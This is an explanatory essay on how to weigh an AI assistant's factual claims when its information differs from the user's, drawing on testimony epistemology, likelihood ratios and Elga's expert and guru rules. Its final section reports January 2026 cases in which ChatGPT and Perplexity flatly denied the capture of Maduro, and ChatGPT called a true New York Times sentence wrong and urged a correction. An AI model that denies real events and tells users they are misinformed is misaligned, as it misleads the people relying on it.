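# How to interpret an AI system's factual statements when it and the user have different information

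## What a report tells a listener, and where an AI assistant's information comes from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a model, a trained network that produces text, to answer users' questions. Many of the answers are statements of fact, and what a user can conclude from one depends on the information the assistant had when it produced the answer. That information may be older or narrower than the user's, or much richer. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied the same problem with human witnesses, and much of what they learned also applies to AI assistants.

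Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks an assistant, with web search switched off, who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is. The assistant says Keir Starmer. The user replies that it is Andy Burnham, but the assistant repeats its answer. The user is right. Starmer announced in June that he would resign (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Burnham replaced him on 20 July (Fortune, 2026). If the model's training data ends in May 2026, it includes neither event, and the assistant's answer was correct when that data ended.

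The user and the assistant have different information states. An information state is everything a person or system has to go on when forming or stating a view. The assistant's answer is a report, which is a statement that a source offers as fact. The source can be a person, an instrument or an AI system. Philosophers mostly discuss a narrower class of reports called testimony, in which a speaker tells a listener something the listener may believe on the speaker's word. They dispute whether a machine can testify, so "report" is the safer term here.

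Philosophers also disagree about when a listener may believe what a speaker says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, for thinking the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists say the listener may believe the speaker by default. The dispute matters less in the Starmer case, because both camps agree that a listener may not believe a statement once they have an outweighing "defeater", meaning a reason to think the statement false or unlikely to be true. A user who watched the handover has a very strong defeater, while one who knows only that the model's data stop in May has a weaker one that applies only to questions whose answers can change.

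Critics of the view that listeners need evidence that testimony in general is reliable point out that people are reliable on some topics and unreliable on others, so a single verdict on all testimony is of little help. Whichever side of that debate is right, users need to judge an assistant's reliability at least as finely, because its answers about British prime ministers, for example, may be excellent up to a certain month and worthless after it.

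### Three steps from a fact to a report

A report is evidence about the world only through three steps: some information about the fact reaches the source, the source forms a view from it, and the source makes this statement rather than a different one or none. The listener has to reason backwards from the statement to the fact.

Legal scholarship on witnesses has a close counterpart. Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, treated assessing a human source's credibility as a cascaded inference, meaning one that runs through several stages. The Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* summarises Schum's three conditions for credible testimony as observational sensitivity, objectivity and veracity. Roughly, these mean that the witness was in a position to perceive the event, formed a belief from what they perceived, and believes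 what they now say. A University of Texas at Austin (1998) lecture slide on Schum's tests adds more concrete factors, including the conditions and duration of the observation, the witness's expectancies and memory, and the witness's stakes, motives and exposure to outside influence.

The Secular Frontier concludes that testimony is only as credible as its weakest attribute. This overstates its credibility if the three attributes can fail independently. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

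In the Starmer case, the error comes from the first step, because the model received no information about July. The second step worked as it should. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that it predicts text well, and in text written up to May 2026, the sitting British prime minister was Starmer. Nearly everything a model "perceives" is second-hand, since it learns from documents that people wrote, and each document is itself the product of the same three steps.

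The third step is easy to overlook with an assistant, because it usually has no motive to lie. But the developer's instructions affect which statements it makes. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the text that the company supplies to one of its Claude models in its consumer apps. When a user simply asks who a politician is, Anthropic instructs the model to describe the person's background, positions and record, and to leave out critics' and supporters' arguments. The lack of criticism in such an answer is therefore not evidence that the politician has no serious critics. Similarly, when a user asks for a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine and the assistant cannot find the product's label, Anthropic instructs it not to give a number from memory, so the omission doesn't show that the model lacks one.

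### Credence and the likelihood ratio

How far a report should move a listener is a question of probability. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability: a credence of 0.75 in a claim is the same as odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is a multiplication:

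new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener has lost track of British politics and gives odds of 1 to 1 that Starmer was prime minister in May 2026. Suppose also that the assistant would name Starmer with probability 0.98 if he held the office that month, and 0.02 if someone else did. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. After the assistant names Starmer, the listener's odds are 49 to 1, which is a credence of 0.98.

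The listener wanted to know about December, though, and that takes another inference. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* uses the example of a witness who places a defendant at the scene of a crime. The court first has to judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there bears on guilt. Here the listener first judges whether Starmer was in office in May, and then how likely a prime minister in office in May is to still be there in December. The Philadelphia Inquirer counts Burnham as the seventh prime minister since 2016. That count includes David Cameron, who was already in office when 2016 began, so there were five handovers in the ten years before May 2026, or one every two years. At that crude rate, the chance of a handover in any half-year is about one in four. The listener's credence that Starmer is still prime minister in December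 should then be about 0.98 × 0.75, or 0.74, compared with 0.98 that he was in office in May.

The user who saw the handover has a different question, which is whether Burnham took over in July or Starmer stayed on. An assistant whose information stops in May would name Starmer with the same probability either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, so the answer shouldn't change the user's odds, even if the assistant repeats it or states it more firmly. If the assistant had searched the web, the same answer would have been strong evidence. It might then name Starmer with probability 0.05 after a handover, for a ratio of nearly 20 in favour of his having stayed. These probabilities are made up for illustration, but the difference between the ratios comes entirely from the first of the three steps, what could have reached the source.

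In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked a similar question about reports of miracles. He asked whether it was more probable that the speaker should "either deceive or be deceived" (quoted in Skeptic's *Eyewitness Testimony*) or that the event really happened. This comparison is close to a likelihood ratio. It fits the stale report badly, because an assistant that names Starmer need not be deceiving anyone, and its documents were accurate when people wrote them. The error comes from applying a true statement about May to a question about December.

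### Where an assistant's information comes from

An AI assistant gets its information from five main sources: the model's training data, the instructions companies give it, the user's messages, stored memory, and any search results or files it reads.

Most of an AI assistant's information comes from its training data. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has no training data. NVIDIA describes the training data for Gemma 4, an openly available model from Google, as web documents, code, images and audio in more than 140 languages, with a cutoff of January 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the training data cutoff separately from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is the last date up to which users can expect the model to be well informed. Both dates are June 2026.

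Cutoffs vary, even within one company's range. In September 2026, Anthropic listed cutoffs of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By November, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Users can look up these dates, but they normally cannot inspect the training data to check whether it included a particular article.

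The cutoff date also doesn't help a user who is mistaken about which model is answering. Anthropic says a safeguard may redirect a question from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is a month earlier. When the company introduced the safeguard, it said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Users can also switch models mid-conversation, so two answers a few lines apart may be based on different training data.

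An assistant's instructions come from the developer and often from an operator, a company that builds its own product on the developer's model. They govern behaviour, but they also contain facts. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5's training data end before these events, and its only information about them comes from a paragraph in its instructions. An assistant can therefore be correct about some events after its training cutoff, but a correct answer about one event in June is poor evidence that it has information about others.

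Users see only part of these instructions. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, welcomes Anthropic's publication of current and past core instructions for its consumer apps, but notes that it does not publish those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, two of its products for longer tasks. Willison also asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that the published text no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool. It said they came from separate blocks of instructions, which Anthropic adds depending on the features in use and which also cover memory and web search. The evidence for those blocks is the model's own account, which needs the same scrutiny as its other reports. An earlier published version contained a shorter rule about the tool, but the model's answer went well beyond it.

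The user's messages are the most visible source, but the user and the assistant can still have different ideas of what the conversation contains. Anthropic warns its model that a user may refer to a file they forgot to upload. The company may also add reminders to a user's message, for instance to keep the model following its instructions in a long conversation, so the model may receive text that the user didn't type.

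Stored memory carries facts from one conversation to the next. Since August 2026, users of Claude have been able to see everything it remembers in their settings and edit or delete any item, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. It excludes subjects such as health and beliefs unless the user turns on a further setting, so a user who described an illness last month may reasonably but wrongly assume that the assistant still has that fact.

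Search results and files can give an assistant material from after its training cutoff. Users can open the files they supplied and follow any links in the answer, so this source is fairly easy to check. It does not guarantee a current answer, though, because the assistant may miss a relevant page or rely on a bad one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false stories, then asked again after publishing articles that debunked them. On a story about AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model then drew on the fact-checks and answered correctly, while two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information. In another answer, a chatbot gave links to fake news articles as evidence.

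### How the two information states can differ

The following cases cover the main ways a source's information can differ from a listener's, starting with a weather forecaster who is missing one fact.

An assistant may be out of date, as in the Starmer example. Separately, it may not know the date of the conversation. A traveller back from six months without news is out of date but can check a calendar and guess what may have changed. A model has no clock, but in Claude's consumer apps a line near the end of the instructions gives the current date, and Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone on the current date. If an operator builds a product on the same model and leaves the date out, the model loses its most direct sign of how much time has passed.

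Training data also lack private facts, such as what a patient felt this morning or what a colleague said in a meeting, and a later cutoff would not change that. The assistant can get such facts only from the user, its memory, or a file.

The assistant can also know more than the user. Anthropic estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 can take in about 555,000 words at once, so it can answer from a stack of documents that its user has never opened. It may also have reached its answer through a long calculation that the user has not followed. In the Starmer case, the user had grounds to overrule the assistant and could state them. A user who knows less than the assistant may find an answer just as surprising, and has to decide whether it is wrong or reflects something they have not yet learned.

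## A weather forecaster who lacks one fact the listener has

When a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, a listener usually becomes 60% confident of rain too. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) asks how confident the listener should be when they know something relevant that the forecaster doesn't. In the example, the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds (scattering particles into them to bring on rain). The forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%.

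The listener shouldn't adopt the forecaster's 5%, because seeding makes rain much more likely. But the forecast is still useful, because the forecaster knows about the pressure, wind and moisture in the air, which still affect whether it rains. Elga says the listener should believe roughly what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding.

In the Starmer case, the user's extra information settled the question by itself. Seeding doesn't guarantee rain, so the listener still needs the forecaster.

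### Information and judgment

A listener who adopts the forecaster's number defers to both her information and her judgment. The listener assumes that she knows everything they know about the weather, and more, and trusts the way she forms opinions from that information. Her information and her judgment can fail separately. A drunk forecaster may misread excellent charts, while the forecaster in the seeding case reads her charts perfectly but lacks a fact the listener has.

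A listener who defers in both respects treats the source as an expert, in Elga's terms. Let P stand for the listener's credences, P' for the advisor's, and H for any claim on the topic. The rule is:

P(H | advisor has P') = P'(H)

The upright bar means "given that". Given that the advisor has these credences, the listener's credence in H equals the advisor's.

A listener who trusts the advisor's judgment but has extra information, X, treats the advisor as a guru:

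P(H | advisor has P') = P'(H | X)

The right-hand side is now the advisor's credence in H, supposing X is true. An advisor can have this credence without knowing whether X is true. For example, a mechanic can estimate how likely an engine is to fail if the owner has never changed the oil, without knowing whether the owner has changed it. If the advisor is already certain of X, supposing it changes nothing, so the two rules give the same result.

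Elga applies the guru rule to a person's own future self as well. Philosophers had debated the Reflection Principle, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. It gives odd results when people expect to forget things. Someone who ate sushi for breakfast today will probably have no idea in a year what they ate, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Under the guru rule, they ask what their future self would believe if given today's memories, and the answer is that they had sushi. The future self reasons just as well as the present one and has only lost some information. (A source that has lost track of the time needs a separate correction, which Elga also supplies.)

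### Working out the number

Suppose the forecaster gives a 1% chance to someone having seeded the clouds, and a 0.6% chance to someone having seeded them and rain following. Her credence in rain, given seeding, is then:

P'(rain | seeded) = 0.006 / 0.01 = 0.60

The listener should therefore have a credence of 60%, twelve times the published forecast. It may help to imagine 10,000 days that look to the forecaster just like tomorrow:

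| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not seeded | 440 | 9,460 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The forecaster doesn't know which row tomorrow belongs to, so she uses the totals and gets 500 rainy days in 10,000, or 5%. The listener knows tomorrow belongs to the "seeded" row, where it rains on 60 days in 100.

Odds give the same result. The forecaster's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. In the table, someone seeded the clouds on 12% of rainy days (60 of 500) and about 0.42% of dry days (40 of 9,500). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 28.5. Multiplying 1/19 by 28.5 gives 1.5, which is odds of 3 to 2, or a credence of 60%.

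This version separates what the two people contribute. The odds of 1 to 19 come from the forecaster's information, and the ratio of 28.5 comes from the seeding, which only the listener knows about. If the forecast had been 30% and the ratio the same, the listener's credence would have been about 92%, so the forecast still makes a large difference to someone who knows about the seeding.

In practice, the listener hears only the 5%. Another forecaster might also announce 5% but think that seeding has no effect, so her credence in rain given seeding would also be 5%. The two forecasts are identical, but a listener should end up at 60% if he trusts the first forecaster's judgment and 5% if he trusts the second's.

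Only the guru rule has this problem. A listener who treats the forecaster as an expert needs only her probability of rain. *Local and Global Deference*, by Gallow, finds that deferring to an expert's credence in each single claim is almost always equivalent to deferring to the expert's entire set of credences. The known exception, due to Haim Gaifman, has three possibilities arranged in a loop. If possibility 1 is true, the expert splits her credence equally between 1 and 2. If 2 is true, she splits it between 2 and 3, and if 3 is true, between 3 and 1. A listener who thinks the three equally likely can defer to the expert on any single claim. But if the listener learns that the expert's credence is split equally between 2 and 3, they should be certain that 2 is true, even though the expert is not. Gallow proves that only loops of this kind are exceptions, and that adding an irrelevant coin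 toss to the example removes the exception.

A listener with extra information therefore has to ask the forecaster for the probability of rain given that information, or estimate it. Asking is easy if the forecaster is available, and the listener can do it without revealing what they know: "How likely would rain be if someone had seeded the clouds?" The answer may be less reliable than the original forecast, because a forecaster who has never thought about seeding has to form an opinion on the spot. Estimating is riskier. Starting from a 5% forecast, a listener who guesses a likelihood ratio of 10 will arrive at 34%, and one who guesses 100 will arrive at 84%. The guess also depends on the listener's judgment about how clouds respond to seeding, and the forecaster's judgment is probably better.

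### Knowing more and judging better

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall distinguishes two ways an expert can earn trust. A database expert has more information, while an analyst expert is particularly good at working out how one claim bears on another. A clerk who keeps a town's rainfall records is a database expert, and a meteorologist just back from holiday who hasn't yet looked at today's charts is an analyst expert.

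A listener with extra information should ask the two kinds of expert for different things. Asking the clerk what the seeding implies is of little use, so the listener should get the records and interpret them or take them to someone else. The meteorologist can't say how likely rain is today, but can say how likely it would be given certain charts and a seeded cloud. Most forecasters are both kinds of expert. Because the seeding is secret, the forecaster lacks some of the listener's information on this one question, but she is still as skilled an analyst. Similarly, an assistant whose training data end in May is a poor database on who governs Britain in December, but it may still be a good analyst of what a change of prime minister usually means for the cabinet.

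When two people have exactly the same information, any disagreement between them must come from judgment. Elga defends the equal weight view, under which a person who thinks a friend is equally likely to be right when they disagree should still think it 50% likely that the friend is right after discovering a disagreement. Suppose two friends watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time, then after many disagreements that friend could conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking a result, which Elga considers absurd. Critics reply that people may give their own assessment some extra weight, or that whoever weighed the evidence correctly may stick to their conclusion. The equal weight view also allows for the circumstances of the disagreement. If two friends split a modest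 restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably be confident, because even before doing the sum they would have expected a ridiculous-looking answer to be wrong. None of this supports splitting the difference in the seeding case, because the forecaster has never seen the listener's evidence and so her 5% isn't an assessment of it.

### Absurd forecasts and experts who doubt themselves

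Both of Elga's rules assume complete trust in the advisor's judgment, which Elga says is rarely reasonable. The listener should expect snow tomorrow if the forecaster is confident of it, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, the listener should conclude that something is wrong with her.

The likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose the listener thinks the chance of an eggplant storm is one in a billion, and the chance that a forecaster would falsely announce one, as a joke or because she is ill, is one in a million. Even if she were certain to announce a real one, the ratio would be only a million, and her forecast would raise the odds of a storm to just 1 to 1,000. Snow is far more likely to begin with, so the small chance of a joke hardly matters.

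Elga's other reason is that listeners should be less than certain of their ability to pick good advisors. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes how hard this can be. To check someone's track record, a listener needs an independent way of knowing the truth, and a listener who has one has less need of the expert. Weather forecasters are unusually easy to check, since anyone can see the next day whether it rained. A listener who still has doubts can give some weight to the possibility that the forecaster's judgment is unsound. If they are 90% sure that it is sound, and would put rain at 30% on their own if it weren't, the result is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 57%.

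The forecaster may also doubt her own judgment. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if the expert is not certain of being the one who deserves deference. Modesty makes the expert rule contradictory. Suppose a listener consults two forecasters, Ruth and Colin, and knows that one of them, the expert, has the better data. Ruth is 70% sure that she is the expert. Given that Ruth is the expert, the listener must be 100% sure that she is. But the expert rule also requires the listener to adopt all of Ruth's opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the expert.

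The most popular repair has the same form as the guru rule. The listener treats "Ruth is the expert" as information that Ruth lacks, and adopts the opinions she would have if she learned it. Dorst and colleagues accept that listeners should follow this rule but show that it isn't enough. In their counterexample, applied to the two forecasters, whichever one is the expert is only 20% confident of that and 80% confident that the other one is. The listener thinks the two are equally likely to be the expert, and satisfies the repaired rule because the listener and either forecaster would agree with certainty if they both learned that this forecaster was the expert. But if the listener let the expert place an even-money bet on who the expert is, the expert would bet on the other forecaster and lose every time, so nobody should defer to such a source.

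Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, a listener defers to an expert if, for any decision, the listener would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own, while keeping their own goals. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X, such as millimetres of rain, and any level t:

listener's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, ≥ t

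If the listener learns only that the expert expects at least 10 millimetres, the listener should expect at least 10 millimetres too. They don't have to match the expert's exact figure. That stricter requirement caused the contradiction. A listener meets the weaker condition exactly when they expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, meaning any measure on which people always expect their own honest estimate to score best.

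Experts can doubt themselves and still meet this standard. If Ruth would be 90% sure of being the expert when she is, and Colin 80% sure when he is, a listener who initially gives each a 50% chance of being the expert does better by letting the expert bet. It matters that the condition covers quantities as well as yes-or-no claims. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a case in which the listener satisfies a similar condition for every yes-or-no claim, but every candidate expert would accept a gamble that the listener expects to lose money on.

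The main results of Dorst and colleagues are about experts whom a listener trusts on every question. Trust in a forecaster covers only the weather, and they leave part of the theory for such cases open. But one of their examples shows that a source can deserve trust on a topic even if its numbers are slightly off. In a weather version of the example, there are four equally likely days. The forecaster gives rain 100% on one of them, and it rains. She gives it 60% on two, and it rains on one of those. On the last she gives it 0%, and it stays dry. A listener who hears "60%" should have a credence of 50% in rain, so adopting her number would be a mistake. But it rains on two of the three days with forecasts of at least 60%, or 67%, and on one of the three with forecasts of at most 60%, or 33%. The listener therefore satisfies Total Trust. The listener can also make money by following her. Suppose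 a ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. A listener with no forecast would have a credence of 50% and never buy one. A listener who buys whenever the forecaster would makes 35 cents over the four days.

### Should an authority's view replace the listener's own reasons?

So far, the listener has added only the fact of the seeding to the forecast. Listeners usually have other reasons too, such as dark clouds outside the window or a memory of last week's weather. Philosophers disagree about how listeners should treat these reasons once an authority has spoken.

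Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's view should replace the listener's other reasons. On her account, the listener would let the forecaster's expectation of rain replace their own reasons about the rain, rather than weigh them together. Jennifer Lackey and others argue that an authority's view, however weighty, is evidence to add to the rest.

The main argument for replacement is accuracy. Suppose the forecaster is right about whether it will rain on 90% of days and the listener, judging by the sky, on 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of days, and on those days the forecaster will be right about 79% of the time. A listener who sides with their own judgment in some of these disagreements will usually be wrong, unless they can tell which ones are the forecaster's mistakes. Worsnip adds that a perfect reasoner might give their own assessment the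 small weight it deserves, but people tend to be overconfident, so dropping it altogether may be safer. The case for replacement is especially strong when the listener isn't competent to assess the evidence at all, as with a layperson trying to interpret raw climate data.

Worsnip thinks Lackey's most forceful objection concerns absurd advice. In a standard example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons, it is hard to see what the patient could base the refusal on. Worsnip notes that the objection is weaker when nearly all experts agree, because well-established science is often counterintuitive.

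Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends replacement but limits it. The patient still has the old reasons, and so can still find the advice absurd, but may no longer use those reasons to judge it. The patient can use evidence from outside the doctor's specialism, such as the knowledge that other doctors disagree. Grundmann also argues that seeming absurd is not in itself a reason to reject a claim. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it would stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess that it would still lie almost on the ground.

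The eggplant calculation suggests that a better test is how reliable the listener's sense of absurdity is on the subject. People have very good reasons for their beliefs about what falls from the sky, whereas their intuitions about very long ropes are poor. This test favours Lackey's side, because a patient's ordinary knowledge about pills, even if it counts as medical knowledge, is good evidence that the doctor has misspoken. The 57% calculation above also favours Lackey's side, because a listener who isn't quite certain of the forecaster's judgment gives some weight to their own.

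When the listener has extra information, the two sides mostly agree. Grundmann holds that an expert's view doesn't replace reasons that the listener believes the expert hasn't considered, so on either account the listener should use the fact about seeding. The two sides disagree about the dark clouds. If the forecaster's view replaces the listener's other reasons, the listener ignores the clouds, adjusts the 5% for seeding and stops at 60%, just as under the guru rule. Someone who adds reasons might treat the clouds as further evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, say, and go from odds of 3 to 2 to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If the forecaster has already allowed for the clouds, this counts them twice. Lackey's view doesn't require that mistake, because someone who weighs all their evidence properly will notice that the forecast already includes the clouds and give them little or no further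 weight. The choice between the two views therefore makes little difference for a careful listener. It matters more for listeners who overestimate their ability to tell what the forecaster has missed.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems and argues that users should add a system's statement to their own reasons rather than replace those reasons with it. One worry is that when a system performs very well overall, users may assume it has already considered their reasons. Lange proposes that users defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference when the question is outside the area in which people have tested the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

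The last of these covers the seeding case, but withholding deference leaves the listener without a number. The guru rule is more useful because it has the listener ask what the forecaster would think if she knew about the seeding, which gives them 60%. Either way, the user needs to know what the source has considered. The listener who seeded the clouds in secret can be fairly sure that the forecaster didn't know, but someone who asks an AI assistant about tomorrow's rain can't tell from a bare "5%" whether it comes from this morning's satellite images or the average for the month. If it comes from the average, the dark clouds outside the window are also information that the estimate leaves out.

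## AI assistants that denied recent news in January 2026

In January 2026, AI assistants firmly denied recent news when several people asked about it. Their answers gave little sign of whether the assistants had checked that day's news or were using training data more than a year old.

US helicopters flew over Caracas at around 2 am on 3 January. A few hours later, President Donald Trump posted that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had been captured and was out of the country. Shortly before 9 am New York time, after major news organisations had reported the story, Brian Barrett of Wired asked several assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired published the answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

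When Wired asked about the US invasion of Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and that the user was probably confusing real events with sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Claude expressed doubt about the story at first, then searched the web and found it. Gemini answered correctly. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the Wired article at length.

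Three days later, ChatGPT 5.2 denied that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize three months earlier. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes reading about the award in the New York Times and asking ChatGPT why she had won. ChatGPT replied that she had instead received the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024, which people loosely call a peace prize, and that this had probably prompted the question.

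Earp then pasted in the sentence from the New York Times. ChatGPT called the sentence "factually wrong", suggested the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. Earp remembered seeing headlines about the award in October, but briefly wondered whether both that memory and the newspaper could be wrong.

### Old training data and the decision to search

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the capture, so its training data could not have covered the event. ChatGPT can also search the web, but the system determines for each question whether to do so.

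Choosing whether to search the web or answer from training data is usually called routing. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, explains that live searches are slow and use a lot of computing power. Platforms therefore rely on automated systems that look for signals in a question's wording and context. Companies don't disclose how these systems work, and the systems sometimes mistake a question about current events for one that training data can answer. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, the system therefore used less computing power on the question, so the answer could have come from old data.

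The Tow Center asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argues that the knowledge cutoff can't explain the difference between the two answers, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

One repeat of Wired's test can't establish why ChatGPT's behaviour changed. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did, and that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. Slashdot commenters also reported correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. OpenAI may have stepped in, growing news coverage may have triggered a search, or the routing may vary by chance between attempts. None of these explanations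 involves new training data, so the Tow Center's main point stands. The error required both an old model and the lack of a successful search, and only the search could have changed within hours.

Later in the year, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* that models differ greatly in how often they search. They sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four companies' models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The developer's instructions explain part of the variation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

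*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was probably too recent to be in their training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran a search for at least 90% of these questions, but for only 1% of 200 general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small ran a search for only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it searched.

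About 58% of the news questions contained a clue to their date, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1 by averaging its points over all the questions. A model gained a point for searching and then answering correctly, and lost one for not searching, unless it still reached the right answer for good reasons. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a date clue, but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one.

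Neither Wired's question nor Earp's contained such a clue. People who have just read about an event don't usually say when it happened. To a model whose training data end in 2024, the same question could equally be about a rumour or a misremembered event. This may be why ChatGPT didn't search, though only OpenAI could confirm it.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because a model's training data stop at its cutoff. It also quoted Marcus as saying that "pure" language models are "inevitably stuck in the past". On this view, users should remember that an assistant may be out of date, and should look elsewhere for breaking news. Several Slashdot commenters agreed, and one thought it stupid to ask a chatbot about recent news.

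The Tow Center replies that this shifts responsibility to users, who would have to anticipate routing errors that depend on signals they can't see. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose when to search based on the question, and Perplexity promises real-time web content. The Tow Center considers it a product defect when a company advertises live search and its product fails to use it on a straightforward question about current events.

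The Tow Center has the stronger case, because Marcus's remark is about models without tools, whereas Wired tested products that could search. But it would be unreasonable to expect a product to search on every question, and searching doesn't always help. Amani and colleagues took prompts for which each model had chosen to search, and scored its answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5, first with search on and then with it off. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41).

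Some missed searches are therefore hard to avoid, but companies have less excuse for the wording of the answers. An assistant that hasn't searched can still easily say that its information stops in September 2024 and that the event may have happened since. As one Slashdot commenter observed, nobody would have complained if the assistants had said they didn't know about recent events.

### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

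People often conclude that something hasn't happened because they haven't heard about it. An essay in the Illinois Times gives the example of a sports fan who worries that their team might trade its star player. If the fan has seen no news of a trade, they can reasonably think that the player is still there. The essay also describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen over the past two decades, because he would have heard about it. His reasoning failed because his news sources gave the subject little attention.

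In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that this inference depends on a coverage condition, which is that the person would have heard about the event if it had happened. For the sports fan, this means that reporters cover the team, would find out about a trade and report it, and have had enough time to do so. The fan must also be likely to come across their reports. If all of this holds and the fan has heard nothing, the player has probably not left.

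On the morning of 3 January, reporters covering Venezuela had already published news of the capture, but the coverage condition failed because their reports couldn't reach the model. Its training data contained nothing from after September 2024, so it would have had no record of the capture whether or not it had happened.

Coverage can also be a number. Let c be the probability that a source would have a record of an event if it had happened, and suppose for simplicity that the source never has records of events that didn't happen. The likelihood ratio of finding no record is then:

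P(no record | event happened) / P(no record | event did not happen) = 1 − c

If a user claims that the United States invaded Venezuela in 2019, c, the probability that the model would have a record of the event if it had happened, might be 0.999 for a model with data up to September 2024. The ratio, 1 − c, is then 0.001, so the lack of a record cuts the odds that the invasion happened by a factor of a thousand, and the assistant can reasonably say that it didn't happen. For a road closure in a small town in 2019, c might be 0.1, which gives a ratio of 0.9, so the lack of a record barely changes the odds. For any event after the cutoff, c is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the lack of a record doesn't change the odds at all.

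Coverage is also thinner for the months just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. An assistant should therefore be less willing to deny something from its last few months of data than something from several years earlier.

The model could accurately say it had no record of the capture, but its information couldn't support the claim that the capture did not happen. The assistant may not be able to tell whether an undated event happened before or after its cutoff, and some models also doubt the current date, which makes this harder. Without a search, a good answer to Wired's question would have been that there was no record of an invasion as of September 2024, but that one could have happened since.

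Perplexity's answer contained both kinds of statement. The Tow Center calls it "technically accurate" because it correctly said that Maduro was president as of late 2025. That description is too generous, because Perplexity also said that no credible reporting supported the user's premise, and such reporting existed by the time Wired asked.

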